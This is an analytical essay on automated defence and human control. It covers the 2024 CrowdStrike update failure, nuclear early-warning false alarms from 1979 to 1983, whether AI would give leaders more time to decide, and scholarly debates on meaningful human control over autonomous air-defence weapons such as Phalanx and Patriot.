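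By 2026, AI agents were also looking for software flaws outside contests. Anthropic reported early that year that Claude had found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software, according to The Cipher Brief. Defenders can patch such flaws before anyone exploits them, but attackers can use the same kind of agent, so finding flaws faster helps defenders only if they can patch them as fast as they find them.

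### The CrowdStrike failure, 2024

The most damaging mistake by an automated cyber defence so far involved CrowdStrike's Falcon software and happened without an attack. Falcon runs in the kernel, the innermost part of the Windows operating system, where it can monitor everything and stop malicious programs before they start. CrowdStrike also sends it small files describing new attack methods, in 10 to 12 updates a day.

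At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released one of these files to all its customers at once, and it crashed the computers that loaded it. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. That is an average of about 109,000 machines for each minute before the withdrawal. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call systems failed. An insurer's estimate, quoted at the congressional hearing, put the losses at $5.4 billion.

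CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the file was approved and how it crashed computers. The rules for this type of update listed 21 pieces of information to check, but Falcon supplied only 20. This caused no harm for months because every earlier update had accepted any value for the 21st item. The new file was the first to require a specific value, so Falcon tried to read an item that did not exist. Because Falcon was running in the kernel, the error crashed the whole computer. The program that checked updates before release was also written as if Falcon supplied 21 items, so it approved the file.

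At the hearing, the committee's chairman asked whether AI had decided to release the update. Meyers said it had not, and that the release was part of a standard process. CrowdStrike's preliminary review lists the company's trust in its checking program as one reason for releasing the update, which sounds like automation bias. There was also no emergency. The file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so the company could have tried it on a few machines first and lost little by waiting.

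CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but crashed machines could not simply download the correction. At first, technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. According to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97 per cent of its Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, ten days after the faulty update.

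### Releasing updates in stages

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, but had not treated the small files as software. It now sends each file first to its own machines, then to customers who have volunteered to receive updates early, then to everyone else. The company collects data at each stage and can withdraw the file before the next one. Customers can also delay or refuse updates, and Meyers said CrowdStrike cannot overrule that choice. Customers who wait are safer from a faulty update but have older protection against attackers.

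A congressman pointed out at the hearing that another security company, Symantec, had already crashed its customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007, and had then begun releasing updates gradually and built a way for a computer to return automatically to its last working state.

Staged release works only if each stage lasts longer than it takes to notice a fault. Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the file to 0.1 per cent of the 8.5 million machines, then to 1 per cent, 10 per cent and all of them, with two hours between stages. If it had again taken 78 minutes to react, it would have crashed about 8,500 computers. With 15 minutes between stages, the file would have reached every machine after 45 minutes, and the stages would have prevented almost no crashes. A company that needs short stages also needs software that automatically halts the release when machines stop responding.

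A defence against a worm like Slammer could not wait two hours, but most updates are less urgent. A company can keep a faster schedule for emergencies, as long as someone has to justify using it.

### How much a quick undo is worth

A reversible response changes the deadline for human judgement. The analyst no longer has to decide before the attack spreads, only before a mistaken block does serious harm. The machine should act first if the harm it can expect to prevent is greater than the harm it can expect to cause:

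*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C* × *T*

Here *p* is the chance that the alert is genuine, *H* is the harm prevented by acting at once, *C* is the hourly cost of a mistaken block and *T* is the number of hours before somebody lifts the block. The table assumes that *H* is $100,000. The costs are invented, but they illustrate how much the time needed to undo the action matters.

| What the software isolates | Hourly cost of a mistake | Time to undo it | Chance of a real attack needed to justify acting at once |
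|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $50 | 1 hour | 0.05% |
| Office laptop | $50 | 3 days | 3.5% |
| Hospital's main server | $200,000 | 6 minutes | 17% |
| Hospital's main server | $200,000 | 1 hour | 67% |

In the earlier example, only 1 per cent of alerts were genuine. A 1 per cent chance of a genuine attack is enough to justify isolating a laptop if an analyst can reconnect it within an hour, but not if its owner has to wait three days. If the software isolated thousands of laptops a day on this basis, analysts would no longer be able to reconnect them within an hour. Organisations therefore need to limit how many machines the software can isolate before a person has to approve more.

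It must also remain possible to reverse an automatic response after it has taken effect. Security software that isolates a laptop usually leaves one connection open so that an analyst can restore it remotely. CrowdStrike's customers lost that connection when their machines crashed, so the damage was hard to undo even though the update was easy to withdraw. Money is also a poor measure of harm in a hospital, since restoring a server after an hour does not help a patient who needed it during that hour.

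### Striking back

All these responses take place on the defender's own network. Striking back means breaking into or disabling someone else's computer, and the case for speed is much weaker there. Once the defender has blocked the attack, hitting the attacker's computer after a minute rather than a week usually prevents little further damage. Exceptions include a flood of traffic that the defender cannot filter out, though network operators can often help to cut that off.

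A defender can block an attack without knowing who is behind it. If harmful traffic is coming from a university's computer, the defender can refuse it whether the university sent it or an intruder has taken over the machine. Before striking back, the defender has to work out who is responsible, a task called attribution. Attackers commonly work through computers they have broken into, so the visible source may be another victim. They can also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained forged traces pointing to North Korea, but the United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence.

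The machines in DARPA's first contest could attack one another freely because the network was closed and every opponent was identified. On the internet, a system that retaliated automatically against 20 attacks a year and identified the attacker correctly 90 per cent of the time would hit two innocent parties a year. Its accuracy might also fall once others knew the system existed. A country that wanted to start a conflict between two rivals could attack one through computers in the other and let the system retaliate.

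Restoring the connection and apologising may be enough after an automated system mistakenly blocks it, but similar remedies may not be enough after a mistaken attack on another country's power company, especially if that country also responds automatically. Investigators may need weeks to establish who was responsible for the original attack, and a defender that has already contained it can usually give them that time.

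## False alarms in nuclear early warning

A government that detects a nuclear attack has at most half an hour to fire back before the missiles land, whereas investigators of a cyberattack can often take weeks. Retaliating would not stop the warheads already on their way, whereas Golden Dome's interceptors are meant to destroy them. Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch, so a government that retaliates against a false alarm has started a nuclear war.

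### Where the deadline comes from

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. American satellites should detect it about a minute after launch, according to a 2020 timeline from Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. Radars detect it later. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, puts the warning from early-1960s radars at about 15 minutes, and at three to seven minutes for missiles from submarines near the coast.

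The United States also needs time to get its own missiles away. A 1975 RAND report, listed by the National Security Archive (2019) in a later collection, estimated that they would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Together these figures give a rough time budget for retaliating before impact:

| What leaders wait for | Minutes before impact | Minutes left after subtracting seven for launch |
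|---|---|---|
| Satellite detection | 29 | 22 |
| Radar confirmation as well | 15 | 8 |
| Detection of a missile from a nearby submarine | 3–7 | None |

Waiting for a second kind of sensor takes 14 of the 22 minutes. The president gets only part of what remains, because officers must first assess the attack and explain the options. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think the president would have less than 10 minutes. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, gives a figure of 18 to 28 minutes, but that includes the officers' work.

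This deadline exists because of a plan to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the warheads arrive. Land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, where an attacker could destroy them. A 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. The Carter and Reagan administrations wrote the option into the war plans. Supporters argue that an enemy is less likely to attack if it cannot expect to destroy the missiles before they launch.

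A government prepared to retaliate after an attack does not have to decide before the missiles land, provided that enough of its weapons survive and someone is left to order their use. Submarines at sea can preserve the weapons. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s partly so that someone could still give the order. If the leaders were out of contact and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. This automation could let leaders wait, but it also left the decision to very few people.

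The Council on Foreign Relations describes another proposal, "decide under attack". During the attack, the president would order the military to retaliate, but only at a set later time. If the president could still cancel the order, the delay would give officers extra minutes or hours to discover a false alarm.

### Test data on a live display, November 1979

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, assesses possible attacks by conference call with other command posts. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), records 1,544 routine calls in 1979 and another 78 about detections that might threaten North America. More senior officers join if the threat seems possible. The highest-level call includes the president, and none had ever been held by the time of the report.

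On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call about it at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

A more serious alarm followed on 9 November, when NORAD's display showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The same picture appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard.

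On November 9, 1979, test data caused a false alarm at NORAD. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but showed no attack, according to a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter (included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). They could check because some sensors sent data straight to their command posts as well as through NORAD. They judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from when the test data first appeared.

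Accounts also differ on how strongly the military reacted. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, while Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the commanders, but he also wanted to reassure the president.

The attack on the screen was a test scenario that had got into the live warning computers. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure in four months of tests, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. Early press reports had blamed somebody for loading the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981),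 a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending. The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, but nobody called a conference. A much longer alarm followed on 3 June.

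The following times come mainly from *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reconciles several official accounts:

| Time (am) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2.27 | SAC's duty controller sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2.28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
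| 2.31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 2.39 | The Pentagon's duty officer, whose display now shows 200 submarine missiles, calls a conference |
| 2.49 | The same officer raises it to the level that brings in senior commanders |
| 2.51 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 2.54 | NORAD formally confirms that there is no threat |
| 2.58 | SAC ends its alert |

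Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Yet the alarm lasted 33 minutes, longer than a missile from Russia would have taken to arrive. The senators accepted that the duty officer called in senior commanders to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but this also set off preparations to launch the airborne command post. The 2023 reconstruction blames checklists that had no step for a display the operators did not trust.

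The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find it. SAC's crews started their engines again within two minutes. NORAD formally rejected the warning after three and a half minutes, but SAC kept its alert going for 17 minutes. SAC later required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

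Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had never been close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machines and starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators are right about the bombers, but the officers were also lucky that the sensors detected nothing at the time. Less than three months earlier, Soviet submarines had launched four missiles in training, and one had seemed to be heading for the United States. In the first half of 1980, NORAD held 69 calls about possible threats. If such events were spread evenly, the chance of one falling within any given 33 minutes was just under 1 per cent. Had one occurred during the false alarm, officers would have had to explain a false display and a real detection at the same time.

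One of these alarms almost reached Carter. In Robert Gates's second-hand account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and was a minute from calling him when Odom reported that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour and the 2,200 missiles fit June better, but Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, which fits November.

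### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

The best-known Soviet false alarm is harder to reconstruct, because much of the story depends on the memory of one man, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. He was in charge of a bunker near Moscow where staff checked warnings from a new satellite system. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer reported an American missile launch, then four more.

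In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out that the satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun had been in line. They inferred that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. They had no direct evidence of the clouds, but the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite the next year to watch the same missile fields from a different angle.

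Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He said in one interview that he called them after two minutes, while Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says he decided in less than five. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system had flaws. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. This was weak evidence, because Soviet radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning and would have shown nothing five minutes after a real launch.

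Petrov had weaker evidence than the American officers, who could check a false display against working sensors. His evidence was that the reported attack did not match the one he expected. The same reasoning would have misled him if the United States had begun with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders.

Petrov may have had one other check. In some interviews he said it helped that the operators watching the monitors had not confirmed a launch, but in others he said he was not allowed to use their information. His reasoning and his claim that investigators wanted a scapegoat also rest on his own account. The alarm and Petrov's part in it have another source, Yuri Votintsev, a retired Soviet commander who made them public in 1993.

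*The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article from the Russian think tank PIR Center, dismisses much of the story. It relies heavily on a retired general, Vasily Lata, who said the satellites were still on trial and not yet part of the system for controlling weapons. The article is right that Petrov could not launch anything and that a higher command centre would have checked other sensors, so the claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war goes too far. But the computer's alert had apparently gone to the General Staff automatically, and Petrov contradicted it without knowing what his superiors would do.

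### Whether AI would give leaders more time

General Anthony Cotton, while head of US Strategic Command, said AI could speed up the processing and sharing of data, according to War on the Rocks. If software could identify an attack sooner, leaders would have more of the half hour to think.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that they would gain much. People must still check the software's answer, so:

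time gained = time saved by the software − extra time needed to check it

If the software saves three minutes but officers need five more to check its result, leaders have two minutes less to decide. Checking could be slow because good test results do not show that a particular alarm is genuine, AI can make mistakes no person would make, and its reasoning is often hard to follow. The 1983 alarm illustrates the first problem, since the earlier satellite data used to train such software might not have included that alignment of sun and clouds.

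Officers do not always have to understand warning software to check it. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, they looked at data from other sensors and could tell within minutes that the warnings were false. They could do the same with an AI system if they still received the sensor data separately. If the software merged the data into a single assessment, they would lose their quickest check, and calling NORAD would help little if its staff could not explain the assessment either.

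The chip corrupted the messages after NORAD's computers had done the analysis, so faster analysis would not have prevented the June alarms. NORAD responded with much simpler software that checks whether each outgoing message matches the original data.

Leaders might also lose any time that AI saved them. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent scarcity of time, which comes from the situation, from induced scarcity, which organisations create. Their example of induced scarcity is Israel's targeting in Gaza, where one source said AI had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and another said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Similarly, if software assessed an attack in one minute instead of five, military planners might expect the president to decide four minutes sooner. FAS (2025) notes that the push for AI rests on untested assumptions about decision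 time.

In nuclear warning, the missile's flight time is fixed, but the deadline for retaliation comes largely from the plan to launch before impact. Changing that plan could give a president hours to decide, far more than any software could save. Amoroso and colleagues treat the shortage of time as inherent.

### Commitments on nuclear launch decisions

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) reports that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Russia was not part of that agreement. The United States had gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The word "informing" could extend that promise beyond the launch order to early warning.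 Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year.

None of these commitments specifies what the person must know or how much time they must have. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about national positions or the meaning of terms such as "human in the loop". The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes the United States, Russia and China as adding AI to their nuclear systems without agreeing on what meaningful human control is. FAS found in 2025 that the US government had no guidance limiting this use of AI. Lin (2025) calls for meaningful human control throughout nuclear decision-making in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, which would include the steps before the president's order.

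A president who ordered a launch after seeing only an AI-generated warning would still have made the decision personally, as the 2024 agreement requires. Amoroso and colleagues propose a stricter test, under which decision-makers must be able to judge whether the system's reports are true. The officers of 1980 could do that because they had direct sensor feeds. A president with less than 10 minutes would have to rely on officers who still had such feeds and were willing to say they did not trust the display.

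## Whether decisions made in advance count as meaningful human control

In November 2014 Lord Astor, answering for the British Ministry of Defence, told Parliament that a few defensive systems, such as Phalanx, find their own targets, but that a human still has to authorise them to fire. Bode and Watts quote the statement. When Phalanx is in automatic mode, the statement is true only if switching the gun on counts as authorising everything it shoots at afterwards.

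The argument about speed also depends on whether decisions made in advance count as human control. When there is only a second or two to respond, nobody can judge each engagement, but people can choose beforehand where, when and against what the system may fire. If those choices count as control, a navy can have both a fast defence and human control. Otherwise it has to give up one of them, at least in the fastest attacks.

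### Decisions that come before the shot

A shot comes at the end of a long process. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof criticised the debate for focusing narrowly on the relationship between a person and a weapon. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis that divides the process into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war, through strategy and target selection, to the attack. At most of these stages, people have far more time than the operator has at the end.

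Van Diggelen and colleagues also distinguish between making a moral decision and carrying it out. When a guided torpedo hits its target, it is carrying out a decision people made when they launched it. The distinction is harder to apply to their other examples, a naval mine that can explode when it recognises the sound of a particular kind of ship and an unmanned vessel that can attack whatever it classifies as a threat. The person who programs the mine knows what will set it off but not which ship will come past, while the person who sends out the vessel may not know what it will classify as a threat. The researchers draw no sharp line between making a decision and carrying it out, and leave experts to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders.

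Phalanx resembles a mine in that it applies simple, fixed criteria. Its three tests of movement leave little to interpret, and a captain can learn them quickly. Patriot also applied fixed criteria in 2003, but they were so broad that a descending jet could meet them, and nobody had trained the crew to expect that.

The American delegation at UN talks on autonomous weapons argued that people can exercise more judgement through automation than by approving strikes at a console. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote its statement that an operator who reflexively approves every recommended strike exercises "little, if any, judgment". They call control through automation indirect, and say it depends on how far people can trust the system's performance. Indirect control is therefore limited by how well the system has been tested.

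Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders put their advance decisions in writing. In medicine, an advance care directive records what treatment a patient wants if they later become unable to decide. An "advance control directive" would record what an autonomous system may do once events move too fast for its commander. Before writing it, the commander would work with the system in exercises, trials and simulations, with the simulations slowed enough for a person to follow each decision. For example, a captain could spend an hour reviewing the two seconds in which a gun picks its target, and then forbid automatic fire in the situations that went wrong.

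The comparison with medicine is imperfect because patients consent to risks to their own bodies, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk. Passengers on a passing airliner, for example, have not consented. Devitt also sets no specific legal or ethical limits, and leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for decisions made in advance to work. This uncertainty is a small problem for Phalanx but a serious one for a system that learns its criteria from data.

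Both sides appeal to the history of the phrase "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* cites Article 36's original demand for control over individual attacks, which a gun left in automatic mode all night would hardly satisfy. Heather Roff, who developed the idea with Article 36's Richard Moyes, argues in a piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that even Moyes's earliest version did not require physical control of the weapon. Roff describes control as coming in layers over time, including procedures and doctrine, so it makes sense to look beyond single engagements. Whether an early decision influences what the weapon hits matters more, though, than what the founders meant.

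### Two conditions, applied to a ship's gun

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a test that does not depend on when people decide. They start from "guidance control", an idea from the philosophy of free will. As Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explains it, people have guidance control over an action if they can reason about it beforehand, can change course for ethical reasons, and reach the decision in their own way. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven turn this into two conditions for machines:

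- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or operation, who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

A captain wants the ship's gun to destroy missiles without endangering anyone else. When a missile flies low towards the ship, Phalanx selects it based on much the same features that would lead the captain to fire, so the gun meets the tracking condition even though nobody approves the shot. The Jarrett's Phalanx did not meet the condition in 1991, when it fired at a cloud of chaff with the battleship Missouri behind it. The captain had a strong reason not to fire in that direction, but the gun did not check what lay beyond the target. The crew could have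 accounted for this by setting the gun in advance not to fire in that arc.

The tracing condition depends on what people knew when they gave the weapon its commands. A captain who puts Phalanx in automatic mode meets it if they know that the gun sends no electronic query to friendly aircraft. The Patriot director who ordered the launchers to ready in April 2003 probably did not meet it, having either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. The director gave that order just before the launch, whereas the captain might choose the mode an hour before the gun fires. By this test, deciding early with an understanding of the system can give more control than deciding late without it.

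The tracking condition is harder to apply because a system can meet it to different degrees. No gun responds to every reason a captain might have, and it is unclear how many reasons a gun must respond to in order to meet the condition.

### Bode and Watts's case against

Bode and Watts argue that good settings are not enough for meaningful human control. Drawing on work by SIPRI, the ICRC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, they divide human control into three elements: limits built into the weapon, such as target types; limits on its use, such as place and duration; and interaction between operator and machine during an engagement. The Campaign holds that no element is sufficient alone. Bode and Watts go further and call the interaction during an engagement decisive.

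Their catalogue covers 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated: 11 short-range systems, 11 that defend wider areas and six that intercept ballistic missiles. They followed each system's upgrades and, where they could find the figures, recorded how quickly it responds and how many targets it can handle at once. Five of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode. Russia's longer-range S-400 takes 9 or 10 seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once.

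Bode and Watts conclude that militaries handed tasks to machines in small steps, and that operators went from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it. Bode and Watts describe the operator's remaining role as minimal but "impossibly complex". Like Hawley's Patriot crews, the operator has little to do until the machine makes a mistake, and must then notice it within seconds.

They also examine five shootdowns by four of the systems. Three are the Vincennes case and the two Patriot fratricides. The fourth is Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. The launch vehicle was apparently operating without the separate radar and command vehicles of a normal battery or a link to civilian air traffic data. The fifth is Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752. In January 2020, hours after Iran had attacked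 bases housing American troops, an Iranian crew shot it down over Tehran with a Tor-M1 system, killing 176 people. According to an Iranian commander, the crew mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. They could not reach their superiors for permission and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data.

Bode and Watts base three conditions on these cases. Operators must understand the system, including its known weaknesses, they must understand the situation, and they must be able to scrutinise the machine's choice, for example by comparing it with information from other sources. The last condition rules out control by advance decisions alone, because nobody can scrutinise a choice before there is a target.

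### Whether five failures support a general claim

Bode and Watts chose the three airliner cases because they were probably the most prominent, and all five cases ended in disaster. Such cases can show how control breaks down, but not how often. If operators lacked time to deliberate in 95 per cent of engagements, including successful ones, lack of time would turn up in almost every disaster, whether or not it helped cause any of them. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to compare the failures with engagements in which crews correctly fired or held fire. The study has only one such comparison, with the frigate Sides, and the airliner was not flying towards that ship.

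The catalogue does not provide the missing rate either. Four systems out of 28 is not a failure rate, since Bode and Watts included some of the four partly because of the disasters. They say the airliner cases also represent similar ones, such as Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983. But a Soviet fighter pilot shot down that airliner, so that case reveals little about automated air defences.

Only one of the five cases, the F/A-18 in 2003, was clearly an automatic launch. People decided to fire at the Iranian airliner in 1988 and at the Tornado. Bode and Watts themselves think the Tor-M1 was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. The Buk's mode is unknown. The cases are therefore good evidence that a person at the console may have little control, but much weaker evidence that decisions made in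 advance provide no control. Several of the disasters also involved bad decisions made well beforehand. Ukraine, for example, had lost more than ten military aircraft over the region in the four weeks before MH17, but its authorities left the airspace open to airliners.

Bode and Watts could reply that control depends on how people make a decision, not how it turns out. A supervisor with six seconds to veto a shot cannot examine it properly, even when the target is a missile. This argument is stronger because it rests on response times and does not rely on past disasters, but it applies only to automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, a system that can respond in six seconds leaves the operator more time than one that needs fifteen, because the system and the operator share the time available. The response times also come from open sources, including manufacturers' marketing. Bode and Watts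 acknowledge that the rules of engagement are mostly secret and that a military may have a system with an automatic mode but not use that mode.

### Two proposals to look beyond the console

DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the US Defense Department should stop using terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" because people can draw the loop wherever they like. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a safe distance. The terms also set no minimum for the person's contribution, so an operator asleep at the switch still counts. DiNapoli's military example is C-RAM, the land version of Phalanx. A former operator described the job as pressing a button that authorises the weapon to track and destroy the incoming projectile.

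Focusing on the human "in the loop" also draws attention away from designers. In 2017 the destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli would apply meaningful human control to the whole system of people and machines, from development to use, and says the argument applies equally to missile defence.

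The loop terms' one remaining use is to show what happens if the operator does nothing, which a crew needs to know whatever else the department decides to measure. The proposed replacement, meaningful human control, is also no clearer. Ekelhof complained in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that nobody knows what it means in practice. Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* adds that one of the usual requirements for such control, that commanders have information about the area, the target and the weapon's effects, only repeats the existing law of war.

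If every early decision counted, every weapon would meet the standard, since somebody always writes its code and chooses to deploy it. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* suggests that because the operator is a "latecomer" to the process, control at the design stage should count only if the design lets the operator influence what the system does.

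Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, would give the operator a smaller role. In Santoro's example, soldiers have a report linking a threat to a white van and must judge any white van they see by context, such as its movements, the time of day and how far it departs from local habits. Santoro argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle put them into a model, although many people think only a person on the spot can weigh them. Santoro also argues that commanders and policymakers should decide beforehand how many missed threats to accept in order to avoid harming civilians, because operators under stress will each strike that balance differently. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was malfunctioning rather than intervene in individual decisions.

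Santoro answers the objection that combat is too novel for any model by arguing that a tired person with seconds to decide is unlikely to handle novelty better. This holds only if the operator has no more information than the system, as Santoro assumes. That is roughly true of a gunner facing a fast missile, but the Vincennes's captain and the crew that shot down the Tornado could have learned more by asking other people. Engineers cannot design a system to respond to information it has no means of receiving.

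Watching for malfunctions also requires enough engagements to reveal a pattern. A Patriot operator in Iraq who waited for a pattern would have seen one or two engagements at most, and one of them might have brought down a friendly aircraft. This kind of monitoring works much better for Iron Dome, which handles many rockets in a single attack, than for a battery that fires once in a war.

Santoro's argument about accountability is more convincing. Military law already distinguishes an honest mistake from negligence and intentional wrongdoing. Courts could apply the same distinctions to an engineer who ignored a known fault, or to an officer who bought a system without testing it properly.

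### The same automatic mode in two places

Suppose a warship has an interceptor with a range of 20 km. In automatic mode, it fires at any aircraft within range that is approaching fast, does not answer the ship's electronic query and is outside the stored flight paths. The captain understands these rules and has tested them. The software mistakes one harmless flight in 1,000 for a threat, perhaps because a transponder has failed or the pilot has left the usual route to avoid a storm.

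One harmless aircraft comes within range every ten days in the open ocean, compared with 40 a day beside a civilian air route. These figures are invented, and the table is based on the assumptions that flights are spread evenly and errors are independent.

| Time in automatic mode | Chance of firing at a harmless aircraft, open ocean | Chance beside the air route |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 in 480,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
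| 12 hours | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 30 days | 1 in 330 | 70 per cent |

The captain, the software and the rules are the same in both places, so the tracing condition gives the same result in each, but the tracking condition does not. In the open ocean, a fast, silent aircraft coming towards the ship is probably hostile, so the rules select what the captain means to shoot at. Beside the air route, an airliner will sooner or later fit the same description, and the rules will then select a target the captain does not mean to shoot at.

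The table also shows how much duration matters. Half an hour beside the route is less risky than a month in the open ocean. A captain under heavy missile attack could reasonably accept a 1 in 1,200 chance of hitting an airliner, especially if the alternative is losing the ship. Leaving the system on for 12 hours in case an attack comes would be very hard to defend.

Real errors are often not independent. If the authorities move the air route and nobody updates the ship's computer, every flight on the new route will be outside the stored paths, so the system will lose one of its safeguards for all of them at once. The captain's original decision may have been sound, but it relied on stored paths that are now out of date.

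### How quickly advance decisions expire

Van Diggelen and colleagues note that the earlier people decide, the less they know about the situation in which the weapon will fire. Devitt makes a similar point using the example of an archer, who has less control over an arrow the longer it is in the air, because the wind can change.

For some decisions, a crew can calculate how long the information will last. Suppose they have checked that there are no aircraft within a certain distance. The earliest that a new one could come within range is:

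time until the check expires = (distance checked − weapon's range) ÷ aircraft's speed

If the crew of the ship in the example has checked out to 150 km and an airliner flies at 250 metres per second, the check stays valid for 520 seconds, or just under nine minutes. An airfield 50 km away cuts this to about two minutes, because an aircraft can take off inside the area the crew has checked. The same calculation works for a ship's gun. A friendly frigate 10 km away that approaches at 30 knots will take just under five minutes to come within 5.5 km, the distance Phalanx's bullets can travel.

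Other decisions last much longer. The durations in the next table are rough estimates.

| Advance decision | What has to remain true | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at objects that move like sea-skimming missiles | Few harmless objects move that way | Years |
| Fire at aircraft whose descent resembles an attack | Friendly pilots return by a different kind of path | Until somebody changes the routes |
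| Treat an unanswered electronic query as suspicious | The equipment works and crews have loaded the right codes | Until the next fault, which the crew may not notice |
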